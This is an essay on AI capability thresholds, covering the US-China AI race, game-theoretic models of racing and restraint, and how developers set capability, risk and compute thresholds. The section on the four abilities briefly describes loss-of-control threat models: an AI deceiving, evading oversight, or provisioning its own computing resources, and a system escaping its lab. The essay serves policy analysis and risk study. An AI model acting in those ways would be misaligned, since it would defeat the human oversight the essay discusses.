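# Capability thresholds that make AI a common security threat to rival powers

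## Rival states, frontier AI and the idea of a shared danger

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each expects military and economic advantage from leading. Some of the abilities both countries are developing could also harm both, no matter who builds or runs the system. Researchers and officials try to identify those abilities in advance and set a capability threshold for each. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that calls for a specified response, such as tighter security around the model or a decision not to release it.

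A better targeting system helps one state at its rival's expense, so the state that is ahead has no reason to give it up. An AI that no one can stop endangers both states, as does an AI that any criminal group can use to disable power grids. It is hard to determine which real capabilities endanger both states more than they give one an advantage, and how strong those capabilities must become before they do.

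### How a model comes to plan, write code and act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. "General-purpose" means a single model can summarise a contract, solve a physics problem and repair a computer program, whereas a chess engine only plays chess. The best-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

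The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. They start with a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make a better output more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

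Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, but most of its skill at finishing tasks comes later, in post-training, when developers reward some outputs and penalise others. People sometimes judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer often can. Code is unusually convenient to train on because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and to spend more computing time on harder problems. A model that works this way can break a large task into smaller ones and compare several routes to a solution, which is the core of planning, though it can also stray from the task or repeat itself.

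An agent is an AI model set up to take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The model itself only turns an input into an output, so ordinary software, known as scaffolding, connects it to the tools and runs a loop. The model generates a step, such as a command, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to revise its plan if necessary and generate the next step. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or somebody stops it. An agent repairing a website might read the code, start the site, find an error message, rewrite three lines and start the site again, without anyone checking its work in between.

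*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier systems by their ability to act. An agent can change files, send messages and operate other systems directly, whereas an answer in a chat window has no effect until a person uses it.

### Models that anyone can download

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. This lets the companies refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer loses nearly all of those powers on release. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific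 Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals and ministries can run it without sending sensitive data abroad, and a country that relies on it does not have to worry that a foreign company will cut off access. Developers in poorer countries can adapt it to languages that the large companies neglect.

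In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, a dangerous skill that first appears inside one laboratory could be on the open internet within a year. Distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can spread abilities even when the teacher's weights stay secret. A government may therefore be able to keep a hazardous capability from its rivals for only a short time.

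### Why the two powers treat AI as a contest

Military use is the most obvious motive, since AI can help armed forces find targets, process intelligence and attack or defend computer networks. Economic power is at least as important. AI that does a growing share of office work, engineering and research would strengthen whichever economy adopted it best, along with the tax base that pays for its armed forces.

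Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, gives a Chinese account of how these motives turned into rivalry. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls that American and Chinese researchers shared conferences and early principles for much of the past decade. American policy, which had treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then came to treat it as a core technology of national competition and finally as a national security priority. Many in China concluded that Washington was using security as a pretext to hold their country back, while officials in Washington increasingly saw Chinese progress as a strategic challenge.

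A concrete focus of this suspicion is the US restrictions on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, judge that the restrictions have slowed China's efforts to catch up. They also argue that the shortage led Chinese engineers to get more from the chips they had, and that export controls only delay very powerful Chinese systems.

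Figures for 2025 in the United Nations panel's report fit that picture. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. China thus produced about a third of the notable models with a much smaller share of the computing power. A count of models is a poor measure of their quality, so this is weak evidence of parity, but it suggests that a shortage of chips has not kept China out of the field. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so many decisions about safeguards and release rest with companies, whatever their governments intend.

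Commentators often call the competition between states over AI an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term for the competition as a whole, though an arms race in military AI could form part of it. They prefer "technology race", because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not one class of weapon. The distinction matters in practice because a cap on general-purpose models would affect hospitals and factories, whereas two governments can agree to cap warheads without affecting either.

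Hatz also describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines the fears of a nuclear standoff with the first-mover rewards of a patent race. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the total risk if it encourages them to deploy immature systems sooner. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives a reason to doubt that each side's own caution will be enough.

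Other states matter less to frontier AI, with a few exceptions. ASML, a European company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the chips. Each dominates its step of the supply chain, which gives its home government some influence over who can build large models. Most countries have no such influence and depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. According to the United Nations panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The panel also considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, since poorer states have less capacity to absorb an attack and recover from it.

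### Where the rivals' interests meet

Brundage and Werner see common ground between Washington and Beijing in the most extreme cases. Neither government wants humanity to lose control of its machines or a rogue group to release a new pathogen. Their interests diverge across the wide range of less extreme cases, where they compete over relative gains and the distribution of power. A single event can involve both shared and competing interests. When DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model in early 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also said that Americans would benefit from the savings.

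Rival states can have an interest in avoiding an AI disaster without being friends. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have this interest without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing its own work. Xiao takes a similar position from Beijing, because the effects of a system beyond control would cross borders and alliances. Bengio and colleagues, whose Singapore document has both American and Chinese contributors, draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but still collaborate on aviation safety.

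The comparison makes the prospects for cooperation look somewhat better than they are. Aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground their planes, and no authority has that kind of power over the two governments. Safety work and capability work also overlap more in AI than in aviation, as Brundage and Werner concede. Xiao reports that officials judge any proposal for cooperation by whether it helps the other side, and that shared concerns have rarely led to practical cooperation. The term "common threat" should therefore refer only to a danger that harms both rivals, whichever of them builds or uses the system, and that neither can remove alone.

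### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could contribute to serious harm. Evaluators begin with a harmful outcome, identify the tasks a person or an agent would have to complete to cause it, and build safe substitutes for those tasks. The substitute may be a set of expert questions, a mock computer network with planted flaws, or a trial in which one group of volunteers does a harmless exercise with the model's help and another does it without. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift that the model provides. Evaluators also try to get the model to show its full ability by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time, a process called elicitation. They can then compare the result with a threshold fixed beforehand. The result depends heavily on the set-up, so Bengio and colleagues want every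 evaluation to record the version of the system, the test environment, the method of elicitation and the criteria for success. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to elicit it. Evaluators need other tests to learn what a model is inclined to do when left alone.

### Four abilities that matter more together

Four abilities come up most often in discussions of AI as a security threat. Planning is turning a goal into a sequence of steps and revising them when something goes wrong. Code generation is writing working programs. Vulnerability discovery is finding software flaws that would let an outsider read, change or shut down a system. Autonomous action is carrying out steps through tools with little or no human direction.

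Each of these capabilities has an obvious limit on its own. A plan has no effect without the means to carry it out. A model that writes excellent code on request still needs someone to decide what to request. A list of software flaws harms nobody until a person or a program exploits one, and it is just as useful to engineers who want to fix them. An agent that acts freely but plans badly tends to get stuck at the first unexpected obstacle.

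A modest gain in planning can turn an unreliable set of skills into a usable one. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each one right nine times in ten, it will complete the whole job about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). If the agent can also recognise a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and the whole job about 82% of the time, even though the agent is no better at any single attempt. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and do no lasting damage, which real tasks do not guarantee.

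The combination also changes who can do harm. A serious attack on a power grid has normally required several kinds of specialist and someone to direct them, and the need to recruit and trust those people makes such attacks harder. A system with all four abilities would remove much of that need. The attackers would still have to choose a target and get access to the model, and defenders with the same tools might fix the flaws first.

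The requirements are higher for an AI that no one can stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as requiring several abilities used in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. These include deception and evading oversight, as well as the planning and tool use of an ordinary agent. The system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against human intentions and a setting that allowed it to do so. For example, an agent with access to a cloud computing service can create new computing resources for itself, while a customer-service chatbot normally cannot. Separate scores for planning, coding and other abilities can leave the combined danger uncertain, because abilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well.

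Governments cannot easily deal with this by banning the four abilities, because an agent that plans, writes code, finds flaws and works unsupervised is also a very good software engineer, and both countries want as many such agents as they can get.

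## When a danger is common to rivals

Since neither country will give up capable agents, any restraint, agreed or unspoken, would have to concern some narrower capability that each government fears more than it fears falling behind. A danger can have that effect only if four conditions hold:

1. The capability harms both states, whichever of them builds or uses it.
2. Neither state can protect itself alone.
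3. For each state, the expected harm (the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost) is greater than the advantage of having the capability.
4. Both governments believe this.

A danger is a common threat, as already defined, if it would harm all the rival states and none of them could defend against it alone. A state may still run the risk if the prize is large, and a government that does not believe in the danger will act as if it did not exist.

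### Four familiar cases

A natural pandemic easily meets the conditions. The disease infects people in both countries, closed borders only delay it, and an outbreak gives neither government an advantage it can use. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated vaccine, the United States later supplied money and experts, and the disease was gone by 1980. But a common threat doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when cooperation is sensible. Washington and Beijing spent much of 2020 blaming each other for COVID-19. An engineered pathogen is a harder case, because military planners may hope to protect their own side first. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme, evidently because its leaders thought the advantage was worth the risk.

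Nuclear terrorism meets the conditions only in part. A stolen bomb could destroy a city in either country, and neither government can guard the other's stores. But a state's own bombs give it an advantage that it will not give up. The nuclear powers all fear the bomb's spread, so they have cooperated on securing nuclear material and limiting the number of nuclear states while keeping their own weapons. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

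A rival's new missile fails almost all the conditions for a common danger. The target may have no defence against it, which satisfies one condition, but the missile endangers only the side it is aimed at and strengthens the side that owns it.

The fourth case is imaginary. According to Mikhail Gorbachev's later account, Ronald Reagan asked him at their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and he said it would. Reagan told the United Nations in September 1987 that an alien threat would quickly make the world's differences vanish. An alien invasion passes every test, but only because the invaders belong to neither side, so neither rival could hope to develop the threat before the other. A dangerous AI system would come from one rival's own laboratories, after years of looking like a source of strength.

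Eleven days before that speech, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to argue over how much inspection to demand in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's study of arms control, opens with this scene. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty that December, even though they had no common enemy.

### Threats that rivals pose to each other

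Those missiles were a mutual threat, a danger that each rival poses to the other. Each side would like to keep its own weapons and see the other's disappear. The usual remedies are deterrence, a balance of forces, or a bargain in which each side gives something up to remove a danger the other poses.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this thinking to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that any great power would disable a rival's project before it produced a system that might let the rival dictate terms to everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible responses range from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on data centres. A state that expects them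 may decide that a bid for dominance is not worth making.

Their argument also includes two common threats. One is terrorism, which they treat as a separate problem. All states have an interest in keeping advanced chips and weapon-making AI away from terrorists. The other is a bid for superintelligence. If the leading state loses control of its system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at risk from the state itself. Sabotage would prevent both outcomes, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect deterrence to prevent many accidents as well.

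That seems too hopeful to me as a general claim about accidents, because deterrence acts on a government that is visibly seeking dominance.

Deterrence does little about an ordinary commercial model that turns out to be uncontrollable, since no rival would have thought to threaten it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if developers make their projects very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which would be dangerously unstable.

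Whether AI is a common threat to rivals depends heavily on what their governments fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI can give one state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. A rival that feared such an advantage might still attack. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, and they find two obstacles. The consequences that deter the country from breaking a promise today may matter little once AI has made it far more powerful, and the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. Even a fully credible promise would reassure Beijing only about American intentions and would not make an uncontrolled AI system any safer.

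### Why shared fear may not be enough

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states ally against whatever threatens them most, judging a threat by its overall power, nearness, capacity for attack and apparent intentions. Britain and the United States fought alongside Stalin's Soviet Union because Hitler's Germany was the worse danger. By the same reasoning, Washington and Beijing would draw together if an AI system came to frighten each of them more than the other did. That could happen late, because a system that might escape control is harder to recognise as a threat than a rival with a navy and a record of hostile statements. It has no territory or army, and its intentions may be invisible until it misbehaves.

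Two states that want the same thing can still fail to get it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. This fear is worse between states because of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade.

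Jervis puts most weight on how much a state would lose by being exploited, that is, by holding back while the other side does not. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the country could survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. This difference could have divided them over building the bomb even if they had agreed on every fact about it. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building. It covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

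Rivals that both want to avoid a disaster may still disagree about who has to give way. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, distinguishes dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, both sides would be better off under a bargain that each is tempted to break, so they need monitoring and enforcement. In a dilemma of common aversions, both want to avoid one outcome but may disagree about which alternative to settle on. For example, two drivers approaching a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. A traffic light is usually enough to settle the order, because a driver who ignores it is in immediate danger. Rival AI powers might resemble these drivers, each hoping the other will slow down.

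Joseph Grieco (1988, quoted in Lieshout) is more pessimistic. He argues that states care above all about preventing others from gaining on them, so a state will leave an arrangement that brings it large benefits if its partner benefits more. This objection is strongest when there are only two rivals, because with several, a state that turns down a good bargain may lose ground to those that accept it.

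History gives only modest grounds for hope. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. One reason they are rare is that inspection intrusive enough to catch cheating can also reveal military weaknesses. Vaynman argues that uncertainty about an adversary makes agreements more likely. States that trust each other can rely on informal restraint, and states that are sure the other will cheat sign nothing. When political upheaval unsettles those expectations, friendly states hedge by writing down light rules, and hostile ones may risk a deal with heavy monitoring because the other side might now intend to comply. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 are a more modest step. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes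 them as confidence-building because they have no means of verification or enforcement.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how much danger it takes to change a state's best choice. Two states each decide whether to cross a capability threshold. If only one crosses, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 7, and if both cross, each gets 5. Each state that crosses also adds a probability p of a disaster in which both lose 100. The numbers are invented, and the results depend on their proportions.

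| Payoff to one state | Rival refrains | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 7 | 0 − 100p |
| **Cross** | 10 − 100p | 5 − 200p |

If the rival refrains, crossing pays better as long as 10 − 100p is more than 7, which means p below 3%. If the rival crosses, crossing pays better as long as 5 − 200p is more than −100p, which means p below 5%. (The table adds the two risks together, which is accurate enough when they are small. An exact calculation for independent risks moves the 5% line to about 5.3%.)

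When the risk is below 3%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by crossing the threshold, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither crossed. At a risk of 1%, both cross and get 3 each, when they would have got 7 each if both had held back.

When the risk is between 3% and 5%, the game becomes an assurance game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. Each state does best to match its rival, refraining if the rival refrains and crossing if the rival crosses. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to refrain. At a risk of 4%, a state should refrain if it thinks that likelihood is more than 50%. The threshold is 75% at a risk of 3.5% and 25% at a risk of 4.5%.

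When the risk is above 5%, a state does best to refrain whatever its rival does. At 6%, a state whose rival crosses expects −6 if it stays behind and −7 if it follows. Following would double the risk, which outweighs the loss from falling behind, so the state doesn't need a treaty or inspectors to hold it back.

Both lines fall as the disaster gets larger, to 0.3% and 0.5% if the loss is 1,000 instead of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In this game, a state would set its first line at that level if it valued the loss at one million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would instead tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control because falling behind seemed unacceptable.

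The numbers also illustrate Jervis's point about exploitation. Suppose a state left behind still gets 3, perhaps because it has secure nuclear forces and access to the benefits of its rival's technology. Refraining then becomes each state's best choice, whatever its rival does, at 3% rather than 5%. Between 2% and 3%, the game resembles Stein's junction because each state wants to cross only if the other refrains.

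States as Grieco describes them are much harder to restrain. If a state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival, the disaster doesn't affect its choice, because it harms both equally. Crossing alone puts the state 10 ahead at any level of risk. A state that adds half of the gap to its own payoff will match a rival's restraint only if the risk is above 8%, and will refrain whatever the rival does only if the risk is above 10%.

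What each government believes about the risk matters as much as the real risk. Suppose one government thinks the risk is 6% and the other thinks it is 1%. The first holds back, but the second crosses the capability threshold, and the danger arrives anyway. If the first government's estimate were only 4%, it would cross too.

All of this assumes that the second state to cross adds as much risk as the first. If it adds none, then when the rival crosses, refraining yields −100p and crossing yields 5 − 100p, so crossing is better by 5 however large p is. At any risk above 3%, the states are therefore in an assurance game, in which refraining is best only if the rival also refrains. A greater danger still helps, because it reduces the trust they need. For refraining to be the better choice, a state needs about 83% confidence in the rival's restraint at a risk of 4%, 42% at a risk of 10%, and 10%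 at a risk of 50%.

How much danger a second power adds by crossing the threshold depends on the capability. Each extra laboratory that holds a model able to help make a biological weapon is another place from which somebody can steal one, so a second power adds real risk. If the danger is a single system that escapes and overwhelms everyone, a second such system may add little.

### Models of an AI race

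Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result in a model where competitors choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The disaster strikes leader and follower alike, so the harm to a competitor is the same whether it goes first or second, and doesn't affect that choice. As a result, there is a range of conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region," where competitors deploy even though each expects to lose by it. A larger disaster widens this region because it makes deployment less worthwhile without giving any competitor a reason to wait.

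The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything, the follower gets about nothing, and the rival is already accelerating. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible and suggest that restraint is easier to arrange early. Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize and making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, though it is hard to see who would collect such damages from a great power.

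Most of this literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the structure. Several teams compete once, the team with the highest score wins, and a team can raise its score by cutting back on safety. If the winner has been careless enough, disaster follows and everyone gets zero. With n evenly matched teams, a team's expected payoff is:

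(1/n) × S + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × S

Here S is the chance that the race ends safely, and e measures hostility between the teams. The first part is the team's chance of winning safely, and the second is what it gets from another team's safe victory. If e is 0, a team is as happy to see a rival win safely as to win safely itself, and if e is 1, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to it, the same as a disaster.

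That last feature is open to objection, because a government may fear a Chinese or American victory and still prefer it to human extinction. The model cannot represent that preference when hostility is total, so it leaves out the case in which a common threat would matter most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit and lets the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the value of winning.

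In one game-theoretic model of two states, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. When the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, both race if the harm is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing will bring victory.

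The worked example suggests why the lines are far apart. When one state races and the other pauses, the chance of catastrophe is already about 12%, and a second racer raises it only to 15%. A large lead creates a different problem. A front-runner that would win 90% of the time on equal terms will pause even against a racing rival once the cost reaches about 1, but the state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

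Their model makes restraint look easier than it would be, because a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence safely. That is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium, under which neither state would win. They acknowledge other simplifications, including a single round of play, two unified states and no disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be.

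The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They add that a system able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind of system to lose control of, and that the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

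Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. That threshold is low largely because they make winning the race alone worth only a fifth of mutual restraint. A government that expected to control its system would choose very different payoffs. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A state concerned with its own survival would then build it.

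They expect verification to make up for the lack of trust, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would be separate from civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification less reliable. A more basic difficulty is that the companies trying to build such systems also sell general-purpose models to the public, so inspectors might find no separate project to inspect.

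Knowing how far a rival has progressed can raise or lower the danger. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it raises the danger because teams that know they are nearly level take fewer precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that advance over time under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast capabilities advance. The effects probably differ because competitors in a single contest use the information to decide how hard to push, while parties to a continuing bargain use it to check whether the other side is keeping its word.

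Some models of an AI race include no common threat. Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2019) assume in *To regulate or not* that a developer who skips precautions moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out only its own gains. A rival has no reason to fear such a setback and might even welcome it.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Most of these models treat the level of risk as known. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behave when they do not know where disaster begins. They put students into groups of ten and let each student pay into a common pool. If the group paid in too little, every member lost a large sum. In one of the four treatments, groups knew that they needed 150 units and how much they stood to lose. In another, they knew the target but not the exact loss. In a third, they knew the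 loss but only that the target lay between 100 and 200. In the last, they were unsure of both.

Groups that knew the target generally reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the target was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. If players know the target, the last few units contributed can prevent disaster, so each player does better by contributing if the others do. But when the target could lie anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, and most of the benefit goes to the other nine players, so the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

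Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Behaviour changed sharply at a certain level of uncertainty. Groups below that level often avoided the disaster, while groups above it almost always failed.

Two AI powers that knew exactly where the danger began could build up to that point and stop. If they do not know, each has a reason to keep going, because every further step brings some advantage and only a little more risk. Errors in measuring a model's abilities add to the uncertainty. Vaynman's finding that uncertainty can lead governments to negotiate does not contradict this, because that finding is about doubt over whether an adversary will cheat.

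*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simplified AI race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, much as the weaker state does in Roussel's "Subversion".

Student groups are a rough stand-in for states. Two governments should find it easier to coordinate than ten strangers, and they can negotiate for years, inspect each other and retaliate. But the students knew that a threshold existed and trusted the experimenter's account of its range, whereas governments may dispute both. The students also risked only modest sums of their own and did not answer to generals, companies or voters. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether uncertainty helps or hinders coordination than of how often Washington and Beijing would fail to coordinate.

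## What a capability threshold is and where published ones lie

Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly where it began. AI developers and governments have no experimenter to tell them where disaster begins, so they set their own limits. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A risk threshold depends on how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and a compute threshold depends on how many calculations went into training it. A red line marks a capability or behaviour that nobody should develop or allow.

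In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report how 166 experts surveyed in 2024 rated statements about thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), and were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28). About two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the averages are weak evidence of opinion in China.

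### What each line measures and triggers

Developers rely mostly on capability thresholds. A typical one, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers check for this ability with dangerous-capability evaluations. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it is usually enough to show that a model is clearly weaker than an older one already considered safe.

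If a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer is supposed to add protections, such as filters on its answers or tighter security around its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these arrangements if-then commitments. An update to the 2025 edition counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks built on such commitments.

A capability threshold can fail because its wording is too loose, even when the tests work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many companies do not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, which can make a large difference in hacking. Many also judge a new model against the AI that people can already get. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none crosses the threshold, however much the total danger has risen. A fixed baseline avoids this problem.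 Anthropic measures one of its biological thresholds against a world with only the best models of 2023, and OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that limits how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 2% to 3%. That adds $100 million a year in expected damage, and a developer with a limit of half a percentage point would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model.

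The 2% and the 3% are hard to determine. American aviation regulators can require that failures which prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, a figure also cited in OECD.AI's article *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, because engineers have decades of flight records and know how aircraft parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI developers have little comparable history and may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The surveyed experts took a similar view, strongly agreeing that a developer should examine a model further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49) but remaining neutral on an automatic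 ban (0.00).

Rival states that wanted to share a risk threshold would also have to agree on whose losses count, because a state that counts only its own citizens' losses can accept a model that mainly endangers the other side.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can estimate this number before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. Crossing the threshold usually obliges the developer to notify an authority or carry out more tests. The surveyed experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous (1.20). Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using it to pick out models for closer examination (−0.17), while other respondents were in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that examination, which may explain part of the gap.

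A red line applies however good the safeguards are. The experts supported having developers stop work on a system that crosses a red line until it no longer does (1.27) more strongly than having them stop at a capability threshold when safeguards are inadequate (0.83). Red lines are difficult to word. A ban on systems *able* to copy themselves without permission might cover any agent that can run commands on a cloud server, including many useful ones. Banning only systems that *do* so is narrower, but nobody can detect a violation until it happens.

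### The best model, the available model and harm already done

Any of these thresholds can apply to the best model in existence, to the best model anyone can obtain, or to harm that has already occurred. For example, a laboratory might find that an unreleased model can shut down a hospital's computers. A criminal might later download a model with the same ability, and eventually a hospital might have to turn patients away.

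A threshold based on what frontier models can do gives the earliest warning. It is the only useful kind for a system that might escape from its developer's laboratory, because the escape could happen before release. For the risk that small groups use AI to make weapons, general availability matters more, unless someone steals the model first. Recorded harm is the strongest evidence, and regulators in many industries act on it, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

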